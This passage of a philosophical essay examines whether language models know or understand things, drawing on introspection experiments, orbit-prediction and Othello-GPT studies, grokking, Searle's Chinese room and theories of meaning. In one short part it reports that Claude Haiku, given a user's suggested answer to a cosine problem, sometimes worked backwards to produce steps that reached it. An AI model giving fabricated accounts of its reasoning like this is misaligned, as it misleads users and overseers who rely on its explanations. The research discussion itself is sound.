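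The table shows results on 1,550 features that the models hadn't seen. The middle column shows how closely a description matched the reference, from 0 to 100. The last column shows results from a harder test on whole activations, which mix many features. This test measures how well a description predicts where the model is active, with 100 for a perfect correlation.

| Source of the description | Unseen features | Whole activations |
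|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, describing itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The model describes itself better than a much larger model does, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But closely related models describe it about as well as it describes itself. The advantage seems to come from having a similar internal format. An observer with that format has the same access, so this isn't quite introspection.

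Still, the experiment shows that models can acquire a degree of format access, which people lack. It doesn't show that the trained model knows more facts about cities than before, or that it could explain how it adds. The researchers chose each vector and gave it to the model, but to explain its own sum, a model would have to find the relevant states without help.

### A decision and a report with a shared cause

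A report can be accurate by coincidence, like a stopped clock at the right time of day. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore reserve "introspection" for reports that are accurate and also arise from the process they describe. To study the difference, they trained models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, chooses between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes, according to a hidden formula:

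U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

Each x is an attribute rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each p is a random weight, so common sense about washing machines couldn't reveal what Samsa wanted. The training data contained only choices and never stated a weight. The researchers then asked the model, in a separate conversation, to state the weights.

Qwen3 32B learned to make good choices before it could accurately report how it made them. After 1,000 steps of training, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only about 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose almost as well, but their reports didn't become accurate.

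The change seems to depend on where the model stores the preferences. In the later version, they were stored five or six layers earlier, where the researchers suspect the mechanisms that turn information into words can use them. Restricting training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in Qwen3 14B also made its reports much more accurate, which fits that explanation.

They then built 32 matched pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well for the same new character, but only one reported accurately. For each model, the researchers measured how much every trained component contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate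 models, but on layer 49 in the others.

The similarity of 0.34 is the best evidence among these experiments that a model's report can share a cause with what it reports, though it is far from complete overlap and the setting is narrow. The experiment also shows that a model can perform well without reporting accurately. At 1,000 steps, the model chose well for Samsa but had very little ability to say why, much as Haiku adds correctly but misdescribes how it does so.

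Researchers could apply Atkinson and colleagues' measure to arithmetic. Haiku's answer and its explanation might overlap more than one would expect, because the explanation includes the step 6 + 9 = 15, and the feature for adding 6 to 9 is active in many other contexts. The steps for carrying and for adding the tens should show no such overlap with the original answer.

### Reasons at the level of content

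Someone who asks a colleague how she got 95 wants to hear about numbers, not nerve cells. On one view of explanation, we should ask only the same of a model. Good reasons concern the content, here the sum, and need not mention the activations that computed it.

This seems right about what an explanation should contain. Faulting Haiku for leaving out its features would be unfair, and would bring back the requirement of format access, which no human meets. But the explanation Haiku gave is also false in its content. An accurate one could say in a single sentence that the sum is somewhere near 92 and 6 + 9 ends in 5, so the answer is 95. A child could understand that explanation, and it doesn't mention the model's internals.

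The view works better if "How did you get that?" asks for a justification. A teacher who asks it may want to know why 95 is correct, and an explanation that carries the 1 answers her fully. If she wants to know what the pupil did, the answer has to describe that accurately. Written steps can justify an answer with or without describing how the model reached it. When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the square root of 64, as the model's written steps implied. When Haiku had to find the cosine of a large number and the user suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards from that answer to produce steps that led to it.

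| Case | Do the stated reasons support the answer? | Do they describe how it arose? |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | Yes | Apparently yes |
| 36 + 59 | Yes | Only for the last digit |
| Cosine with a suggested answer | No | No |
| Shoppers and stockings | No | Apparently not |

Haiku's explanation is much less worrying than the one about the cosine, because anyone who checks it will find that the answer is correct. Whether the model knows the sum depends more on what supports the answer than on how the model arrived at it.

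Some philosophers think that people often learn about their own minds by thinking about the world. Singh and colleagues mention Alex Byrne's account, on which a person finds out whether she believes something by considering whether it is true. A model could find out what it believes about 36 + 59 by working out the sum again. That would be a sensible way to report its belief, but it couldn't reveal how the model first reached that belief, since it would work equally well if the first answer had been a lucky guess.

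If a model's stated reason does more than accompany its answer, it should be able to change that answer. An experimenter could test this by reversing the features for the final 6 while Haiku answers, so that it writes 98, then restoring them and asking for an explanation. If Haiku explained that 6 and 9 make 15 but still arrived at 98, its stated reasons would not affect its answer. If it worked through the carrying and corrected its answer to 95, it would have a reason for 95 that it could both state and use, even though it had not used that reason at first.

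## A model that predicts orbits without finding the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation later explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry didn't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict simulated orbits to see whether it would also learn Newton's law. It predicted the orbits almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict forces, it didn't recover the law. It seems natural to say that the model knew where the planets would be but didn't understand why.

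### Knowing and understanding

Jonathan Kvanvig (2003) imagined someone who can correctly answer any question about the Comanche's dominance of the southern plains of North America. She isn't guessing, and she sees how the facts fit together, so she seems to understand it. But suppose almost every book about it is wrong, and she happened to pick up the only accurate one. Her beliefs are then true by luck, like the traveller's belief about the water under the rock, and many epistemologists would deny that she has knowledge. Kvanvig thought she would still understand the subject, and concluded that understanding isn't a kind of knowledge.

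A person can also know something without understanding it. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a child learns from a fire officer that a house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child now knows why it burned down, but has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

Alison Hills explains what the child is missing as a set of abilities. Let p be the fact that the house burned down, and q the fact that its wiring was faulty. Someone who understands why p can usually:

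- follow another person's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in her own words;
- infer p, or that p is likely, from q;
- infer a similar conclusion p′ from a similar cause q′, for instance that an overloaded socket may start a fire next door;
- give q as the explanation when told p;
- give q′ as the explanation when told p′.

Other philosophers think that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Paulina Sliwa holds that understanding why something happened is simply knowing why it happened. On this view, the child understands a little, and an electrician understands more because she knows more. Stephen Grimm has argued that luck can destroy understanding as well as knowledge. If the author of the only accurate book had made everything up and been right by accident, its reader probably would not understand the Comanche.

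Both sides can agree that the electrician has something the child lacks, that she can use it in new cases, and that someone may know an isolated fact without it. So a model's failure to understand gravity is no evidence that it doesn't know where the Eiffel Tower is.

### Training a model on orbits

Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the bodies' positions weekly or every six months, and turned each coordinate into a token by assigning it to one of 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token, as a language model does.

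The model's predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems it hadn't seen. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

However, someone could make these predictions without knowing what a force is, by fitting an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continuing the curve. To test whether the model was doing this or using the law of gravity, Vafa and colleagues looked at its inductive bias, meaning the kind of pattern it tends to learn from very little data.

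A simple case shows how the test works. Suppose a walker starts at the left end of a line and takes steps to the left or right. "Right" and "right, right, left" both take her to the second position, while "right, right" takes her to the third. An experimenter gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on a few labelled sequences. She repeats this many times with new random labels. If the model keeps track of position, it should satisfy two conditions:

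- It gives "right" and "right, right, left" the same label every time, because they lead to the same place.
- It often gives "right" and "right, right" different labels, because they lead to different places.

A model that gave every sequence the same label would meet only the first condition, so the test needs both.

For orbits, the equivalent of the walker's position is the planet's state: the masses and the relative position and velocity. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the right answer depended only on this state, and fine-tuned the model separately on each. The model often gave similar answers for planets in very different states, and different answers for planets in nearly the same state.

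### The laws it implied

They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force between a planet and its star. In Newton's theory, this is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out what law the model's predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches through possible formulas for one that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems:

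| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted forces (up to a constant) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't even include distance. For comparison, the researchers gave a very simple program the true states instead of a list of positions. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

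The table is better evidence that the model had no single law of gravity than that it had five. A search for formulas will return an odd formula when the numbers follow no simple law, and a different sample may produce a different one.

Part of the task was also unfair, because a light planet's path around a heavy star barely depends on the planet's own mass. A list of positions therefore doesn't reveal that mass, although the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose motions reveal both masses. The best formula for that model was m₁/exp(r), which gives a force that weakens with distance but is still wrong.

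### Giving the problem to general language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general models from 2025. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. The researchers told the models that the star was at the origin, but not that the numbers they had to fill in were forces.

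Anyone who thinks of Newton's law can solve this with a calculator. In the paper's sample prompt, the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance is 26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728.3, and multiplying it by the force gives 0.0212. The same calculation with another of the given forces also gives 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the force should be 0.0212/656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

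Most of the models' predictions were poor, though the formulas fitted to them were simpler than those in the table. The experiment was small, used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and measured something different from the orbit experiment. These models had been trained on a lot of text about Newton's law and could presumably have stated it, but they failed to recognise a problem that it solves. On Hills's list, that is a failure to use an explanation in a new case.

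### Whether the set-up was to blame

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit model failed because of how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. The model starts training with no information about which of the 7,000 bins are next to each other, so it has to learn the layout of space before it can learn anything about distance. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned this layout only roughly. A circular orbit, for example, came out as a set of fuzzy clouds. A model that can't reliably work out the distance r is unlikely to learn that gravity weakens in proportion to 1/r².

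They fixed this by giving the model coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then tended to build up as it predicted further ahead, so they added noise to the training data to make the model more robust. With these changes, transformers learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did.

To get from Kepler to Newton, they also restricted how far back the model could look. If x(t) is a planet's position and Δ is a short interval, then:

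x(t + Δ) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δ) + a(t)Δ²

Here a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's current motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the star. A model given only the latest positions can't fit an ellipse to the whole orbit, so it needs something like a(t) to predict well. Liu and colleagues report that models with short contexts represent Newtonian forces internally, while models with long contexts still fit curves to the orbit.

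This is good evidence that transformers can represent gravitational forces, but not that they will whenever they predict orbits well, because the long-context models predicted well without doing so. Also, the orbits in Liu and colleagues' simplified dataset all have the same central mass, so learning how force varies with distance there is easier than finding a law that covers stars of different masses.

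### A network that tracks an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes how researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists. They never showed it a board or told it the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves almost every time. It did so even in games that began with a move they had excluded from the training data as an opening, which ruled out simple memorisation.

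The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, but they were non-linear, so they may have computed much of the board state themselves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removed most of this doubt by showing that simple linear probes also worked when they were trained to identify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white.

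Both groups also changed a disc's colour in the model's activations, and the model began to choose moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. The board encoding therefore meets Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, unlike the hidden knowledge about the Volvo bus. It is also a world model in a fairly strong sense, although it represents only a board of 64 squares. This is a problem for anyone who, like L. A. Paul, denies that language models have world models.

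The result holds across different networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they all learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways.

### How complete the board is

Training on legal moves rewards a model for tracking the board only as far as the board affects which moves are legal. Take a row of four squares, ignore the rest of the board, and suppose that Black is about to move:

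```
Row A:   empty   white   black   black
Row B:   empty   white   black   white
```

In both rows, Black's only legal move is the empty square on the left. A model could confuse the two rows without making a mistake on this turn, but it would be wrong about who has more discs.

Vafa and colleagues found errors like this when they trained Othello models further to write out the whole board. The models' boards were often wrong, but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Similarly, in the inductive-bias test, models were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves.

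The transformer did surprisingly poorly on that test, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, the same as a copy with no Othello training, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, lower than the untrained copy's 0.84. But the same paper has evidence that Othello training helped. When the task was to say which colour had more discs, the trained model learned to answer correctly 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. The trained model had evidently stored useful information about the board, even if it didn't rely on the board by default when it had only a few examples.

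The way Othello-GPT encodes the board is also less unified than the word "model" suggests. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model updates its board and then works out the legal moves from it. Researchers have found that it does this partly through many narrow rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighbours are occupied. Some neurons track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common late in the game. Near the end, the model also seems to rely less on its board, perhaps because few squares are left and shortcuts work well enough.

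### Three levels of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections. They distinguish three levels according to what a model connects, and match each with a mechanism that researchers can look for:

| Level | What the model connects | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
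| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | A feature, usually a direction in the space of possible activations | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Things and their properties, as facts | Learned links between features, or an internal model that changes with events | Marie Curie was a physicist; the Othello board |
| Principled | Many facts under one rule | A circuit, meaning a group of components that computes the answer for a whole class of inputs | Addition on a circle |

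The bridge feature, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers raised the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, which shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

"Understanding" is a generous word for the middle level. A link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris is a stored fact, like the one Pritchard's child has about the wiring. The word fits the Othello board better, because changing one disc affects which moves are legal elsewhere. Only the principled level comes close to what Hills means by "understanding why".

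### Adding numbers on a circle

The best example of the principled level is a very small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Their clock had 113 numbers, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. The model was trained on some of the 12,769 possible sums and had to compute the others.

At first the network memorised the sums it had seen and got most of the rest wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The training penalised large parameters, which favoured a compact general method over a long list of memorised answers. The researchers switched off different parts of the network at different stages of training. They found that the general method had formed gradually alongside the memorised answers,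 and that accuracy jumped as the penalty removed those answers.

The method treats each number as a rotation. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. The network combines two rotations using these identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 9 + 5, they give:

cos(A + B) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

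These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The wrapping needs no extra step, because 420° and 60° are the same point on a circle.

The network then scores every possible answer c by how close it is to that point, using the cosine of the angle between them. The trouble is that cosine is nearly flat around its peak, so 1 and 3 get 0.87, almost as much as the right answer. To separate them, the network repeats the calculation with the rotations sped up by various factors and adds the scores. Here are the results for the 12-hour clock at one, three and five times the normal speed:

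| Answer | Speed 1 | Speed 3 | Speed 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

At speed 3 alone, the network couldn't distinguish 2 from 6 or 10. Together, the three speeds leave only one answer with a positive score. The real network used five speeds for its 113 numbers.

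### Whether a principle has to be statable

Beckmann and Queloz argue that this circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. It relies on true identities, covers thousands of sums with one principle, and works for sums outside the network's training data.

But a clock also adds by rotating. If someone moves its hour hand forward nine hours from twelve and then five more, it points to 2, and nobody thinks the clock understands addition. The network found its method through training, whereas a clockmaker designed the clock, but this difference probably doesn't matter much to what they understand now. If an engineer copied the network's parameters into a new machine, the copy, which was never itself trained, would presumably understand addition as well as the original.

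The network also does poorly on Hills's list. It can infer the answer from two numbers, including numbers it hasn't seen together, but it can't follow or give an explanation, because it can only output the numbers from 0 to 112. Similarly, the rule about "she" and "Mary" guides native speakers' judgements but doesn't help them understand why some readings are impossible.

Several arguments from 2026 support a less demanding standard for understanding. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a system understands a property of a thing if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing, and supports reliable predictions. The system doesn't have to put its model into words, and Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often meet this definition. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large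 Language Models*, add that a simple training objective doesn't imply simple processing, and make much the same comparison with evolution as Herrmann and Levinstein. They also argue that mental capacities come in degrees, so failing one kind of task doesn't show that a model has no understanding.

Freeborn nevertheless gives reasons to think something important is missing. Scientists look for principles that they can write in symbols, use to reduce complicated things to simpler ones, and apply across many subjects. Freeborn thinks deep learning systems generally fall short of this because their internal models don't match the symbols scientists use to describe a phenomenon, don't explicitly reduce it to simpler things, and only weakly unify different subjects.

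Beckmann and Queloz have a similar worry about large language models, which use sound circuits and crude shortcuts side by side. Claude does this in a milder way when it adds 36 and 59. A model may have a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is valid and still reject a valid argument because its premises sound silly. Many right answers therefore don't show that the model used the principle to reach them. People take shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing this and looking for a simpler, more general explanation.

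In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target. They ask people to specify the system, the target and the relation, and don't defend any one definition. The orbit model understands planets' motion very well if that means being able to predict where they go, but the evidence suggests that it doesn't understand gravity if that means having an internal model of gravity.

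This helps less with the addition network, where the internal model is right and the doubt is about what the network can do with it. The problem can't be that the method is opaque to the network's makers, since researchers have worked it out in detail, and the parity reply rules out the objection that it is opaque to the network itself. But a physicist can use Newton's law to explain a tide, criticise a bad argument and recognise when a new problem requires it. The network uses its principle only to produce sums, so the principle serves a single project, like the rat's aversion to one food.

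The general models in the force experiment had nearly the opposite problem, because they had plenty of text about gravity to draw on but didn't apply it to a list of numbers. It would be much more reasonable to say that a model understands gravity if one internal state shaped both its predictions and its explanations. Researchers could test for this by altering the state so that force fell with the cube of the distance instead of the square, then checking whether the model's predicted forces and its explanation of them changed together.

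## The Chinese room and whether stored symbols are about anything

When researchers say that a model's activations represent an Othello disc, they assume that the activations are about the disc, and aren't just numbers that someone has matched with it. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that running a program is never enough by itself to make a computer's states about anything. If he is right, and nothing else makes a model's states about things, then the model can't know that Paris is the capital of France, because none of its states is about Paris.

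### A man who follows rules for Chinese

Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant, it could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, though the story never said so. Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. Locked in a room, he receives stories and questions in Chinese, which he can't read, and rules in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shape. His argument goes roughly like this:

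1. A man who knows no Chinese can follow the program's rules.
2. By following them, he can give answers as good as a native speaker's.
3. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
4. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant to understanding that he lacks.
5. So running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

The man lacks intentionality, the property of being about something. He knows that one squiggle goes after another, but for him no squiggle stands for hamburgers. Searle says computers "have only a syntax but no semantics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies his main target as functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causal role, whatever it is made of.

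The argument doesn't depend on Schank's methods. The rules in the room could be a language model's parameters, with instructions for multiplying and adding them. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion such steps for each token, so a man doing one step a second would take about 500 years to produce one token. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, but it is much less clear what his ignorance shows about a process in which he plays a small part.

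### The systems reply and the robot reply

Defenders of the "systems reply" accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system does understand it. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

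This answer has a gap, because a whole can lack what one of its parts has. An office building can contain a Chinese speaker without understanding Chinese. Searle also denies that the memorised system understands anything, because it doesn't know that the stories are about restaurants, but his opponents dispute exactly that. He has a better point about the burden of proof. The only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it turns the right inputs into the right outputs, and he thinks a stomach could be described as processing information too.

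In the robot reply, the computer controls a body with a camera and limbs, so its symbols have causal links to hamburgers. Searle first points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that symbol manipulation alone isn't enough for understanding. He then puts the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

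Again, the man's ignorance may not be decisive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* notes that the robot reply resembles causal theories of reference, on which a symbol can stand for something because of how it is connected to that thing. If such a theory is right, the symbol can stand for the thing whether or not the man knows about the connection.

Searle thinks intentionality depends on the causal powers of brains, much as photosynthesis depends on particular chemistry. He allows that Martians made of different stuff might have it too, but he doesn't say which causal powers matter, so his view can't be used to test whether a model has intentionality. His argument concludes only that running a program isn't enough for intentionality. Someone who thinks a model's states are about Paris because of where they came from can accept that conclusion.

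### Every conversation on tape

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described another machine that gives good answers without understanding. Programmers list every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are sensible. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the user then types C, the machine does the same with conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

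Block concludes that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on how a system produces it, and not just on what the system would say. (*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is what shows its lack of intelligence, and not the process inside it.)

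Nobody could build the machine. Block assumes, arbitrarily by his own account, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

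But the size matters in a comparison with a language model. A few billion parameters can hold only a tiny fraction of those conversations, so a model that replies sensibly to new ones has to work out most of its replies. Nobody thought of those replies in advance. Block accepts that if engineers built a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to her parents.

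Some of what a model does is still close to looking things up, as GPT-4's recall of *Pride and Prejudice* seems to be. But the small network that adds numbers on a circle learned a general method, so Evans's question about lists and reusable parts needs a separate answer for each ability. A good answer wouldn't refute Searle, though, because a system could work out its replies using symbols that are about nothing.

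### Borrowed and original meaning

The word "Paris" in a printed encyclopaedia is about Paris only because people use it to refer to the city. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A person's thought about Paris seems to have original intentionality, because it doesn't need a reader to give it meaning. Some intentionality has to be original, or there would be nothing to derive the rest from.

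Searle thinks that computers have only the derived kind. On his view, any meaning a computer's symbols appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. He compares this to saying that an automatic door "knows" when to open. To decide whether a model is different, one needs an account of what makes a brain state about something. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply several accounts that appeal only to physical processes. They apply these to a model's activations rather than to the text it writes, which is the right place to look when asking whether the model knows something.

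### Information

Smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske's definition says that a state carries the information that p if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of p given that state is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable. What a model has stored about the capital of France seems to qualify, because it depended on which city is the capital.

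But the stored fact also carries information about the texts, and it carries at least as much. Let F be which city is the capital, T what the training texts say, and S what the model stores. If F affects S only through T, then:

I(F; S) ≤ I(T; S)

Here I(X; Y) measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. So if a state is about whatever it carries the most information about, the model's state is about text.

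The same theory would imply that people see only the images on their retinas, because light from a tree reaches the brain only through the eye. The usual solution is to look for what stays constant. A tree produces a different retinal image from every angle, but the viewer's brain ends up in much the same state, so the state tracks the tree better than it tracks any one image. Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is similar, since the descriptions and pictures that activate it have little in common except the bridge. If a model reaches the same state for "Paris is the capital of France" in English, Finnish and Chinese, there is a good case that the state is about France rather than a string of words. A sceptic can still say that it is about texts *that mean* that Paris is the capital, but that description already refers to Paris.

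A theory of content also has to allow for mistakes. A state can't carry the information that p when p is false, so Dretske, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, held that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of a learning period. For a model, that period would presumably be training. If France moved its capital to Lyon tomorrow, the model's state would still mean that the capital is Paris, and would now be false. The account works less well for errors that a model learns from its training texts. If every text had wrongly named Sydney as Australia's capital, no state could have carried the information that Sydney was the capital, yet the model would surely have misrepresented Australia, if it can represent Australia at all.

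On most accounts, an internal state must do more than carry information about something to represent it. Goldstein and Levinstein consider four further conditions: that the state affects what the system does, that reasoning with it follows familiar patterns, that its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents, and that some process of selection produced it. They argue that the states of language models meet all four and also carry information. The Othello board is one of their main examples, and the colour-changing experiments are particularly good evidence that such a state affects what the model does.

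### Function by selection

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from biological functions. A heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier hearts survive and be copied. Similarly, a brain state that makes a frog snap at flies is about food, because catching food explains why frogs have that state. The frog can misrepresent a lead pellet as food, since the state still has the same function when it fails to catch food.

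Next-token training also keeps what works, but it rewards predicting the text correctly even when the text is wrong. This suggests that the function of the state behind "Paris" is to track what people write. Someone who thinks the state is about Paris can reply that the prediction usually succeeds because Paris is the capital, which is why so many people write that it is. Philosophers have a similar dispute about the frog, since its state could instead be about small dark moving things, which are usually food in the frog's pond.

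When developers later train a model as an assistant, people or other models rate its answers, and an answer that names the wrong capital should get a low rating. The state then survives partly because it is true, not only because it matches some text. Mollo and Millière argue that this kind of feedback is what allows current models to overcome the problem of connecting words to the world, according to *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024). The argument works well for capitals, which raters can easily check, but where raters share a mistake, training rewards the model for repeating it.

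Training may also not count as selection in Millikan's sense, because evolution selects among many competing organisms, while training repeatedly adjusts a single set of parameters. Goldstein and Levinstein think training is close enough. If they are right, what a model's states are about depends on how its parameters were produced. If a computer happened to pick exactly the same parameters at random, the resulting model would give the same answers about France, but none of its states would be about France.

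### Words with a history

Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning. They defined form as the observable side of language, such as marks and sounds, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. In their best-known example, which Gomes and Shyam retell, two people on separate desert islands talk through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that has never been to the surface taps the cable and learns to predict their replies. Bender and Koller say the octopus will never grasp what the words mean, however well it predicts them.

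Gomes and Shyam reply that texts are more than bare form, because centuries of observation and research have shaped them. People also learn about most things without direct contact. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, and a historian's evidence about him is nearly all text. But the historian, unlike the octopus, has met other people, so the example shows that a *particular* word can get its meaning through text but not that all words could at once.

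In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine someone who first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from an unreliable website, where he reads that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel actually proved it. When the reader repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so he refers to Peano even though he believes almost nothing true about him. His word refers to Peano because of how earlier speakers used it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can inherit reference in the same way, because its training texts are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

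On this theory, "Paris" in a model's answer refers to Paris. Other philosophers think the theory makes reference too easy. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, denies that a word's history generally grounds what it refers to, and *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that reference becomes too thin if it is only a link back through the training data to an object. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their theory gives limited support to the claim that models know things. A parrot that picked up "Peano" from a lecturer might be uttering a word that refers to Peano, but that would not mean it had a thought about him.

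Meaning may also lie largely in how concepts relate to each other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as one of three common replies to sceptics, and notes that people don't ground concepts such as justice and prime number directly in perception either. This reply works better for "prime number" than for "Paris", since a fictional city could have the same pattern of relations as a real one. The same overview cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

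### Whether meaning needs an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend a position close to Bender and Koller's with a different argument. They claim that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that models lack those intentions, so their outputs mean nothing.

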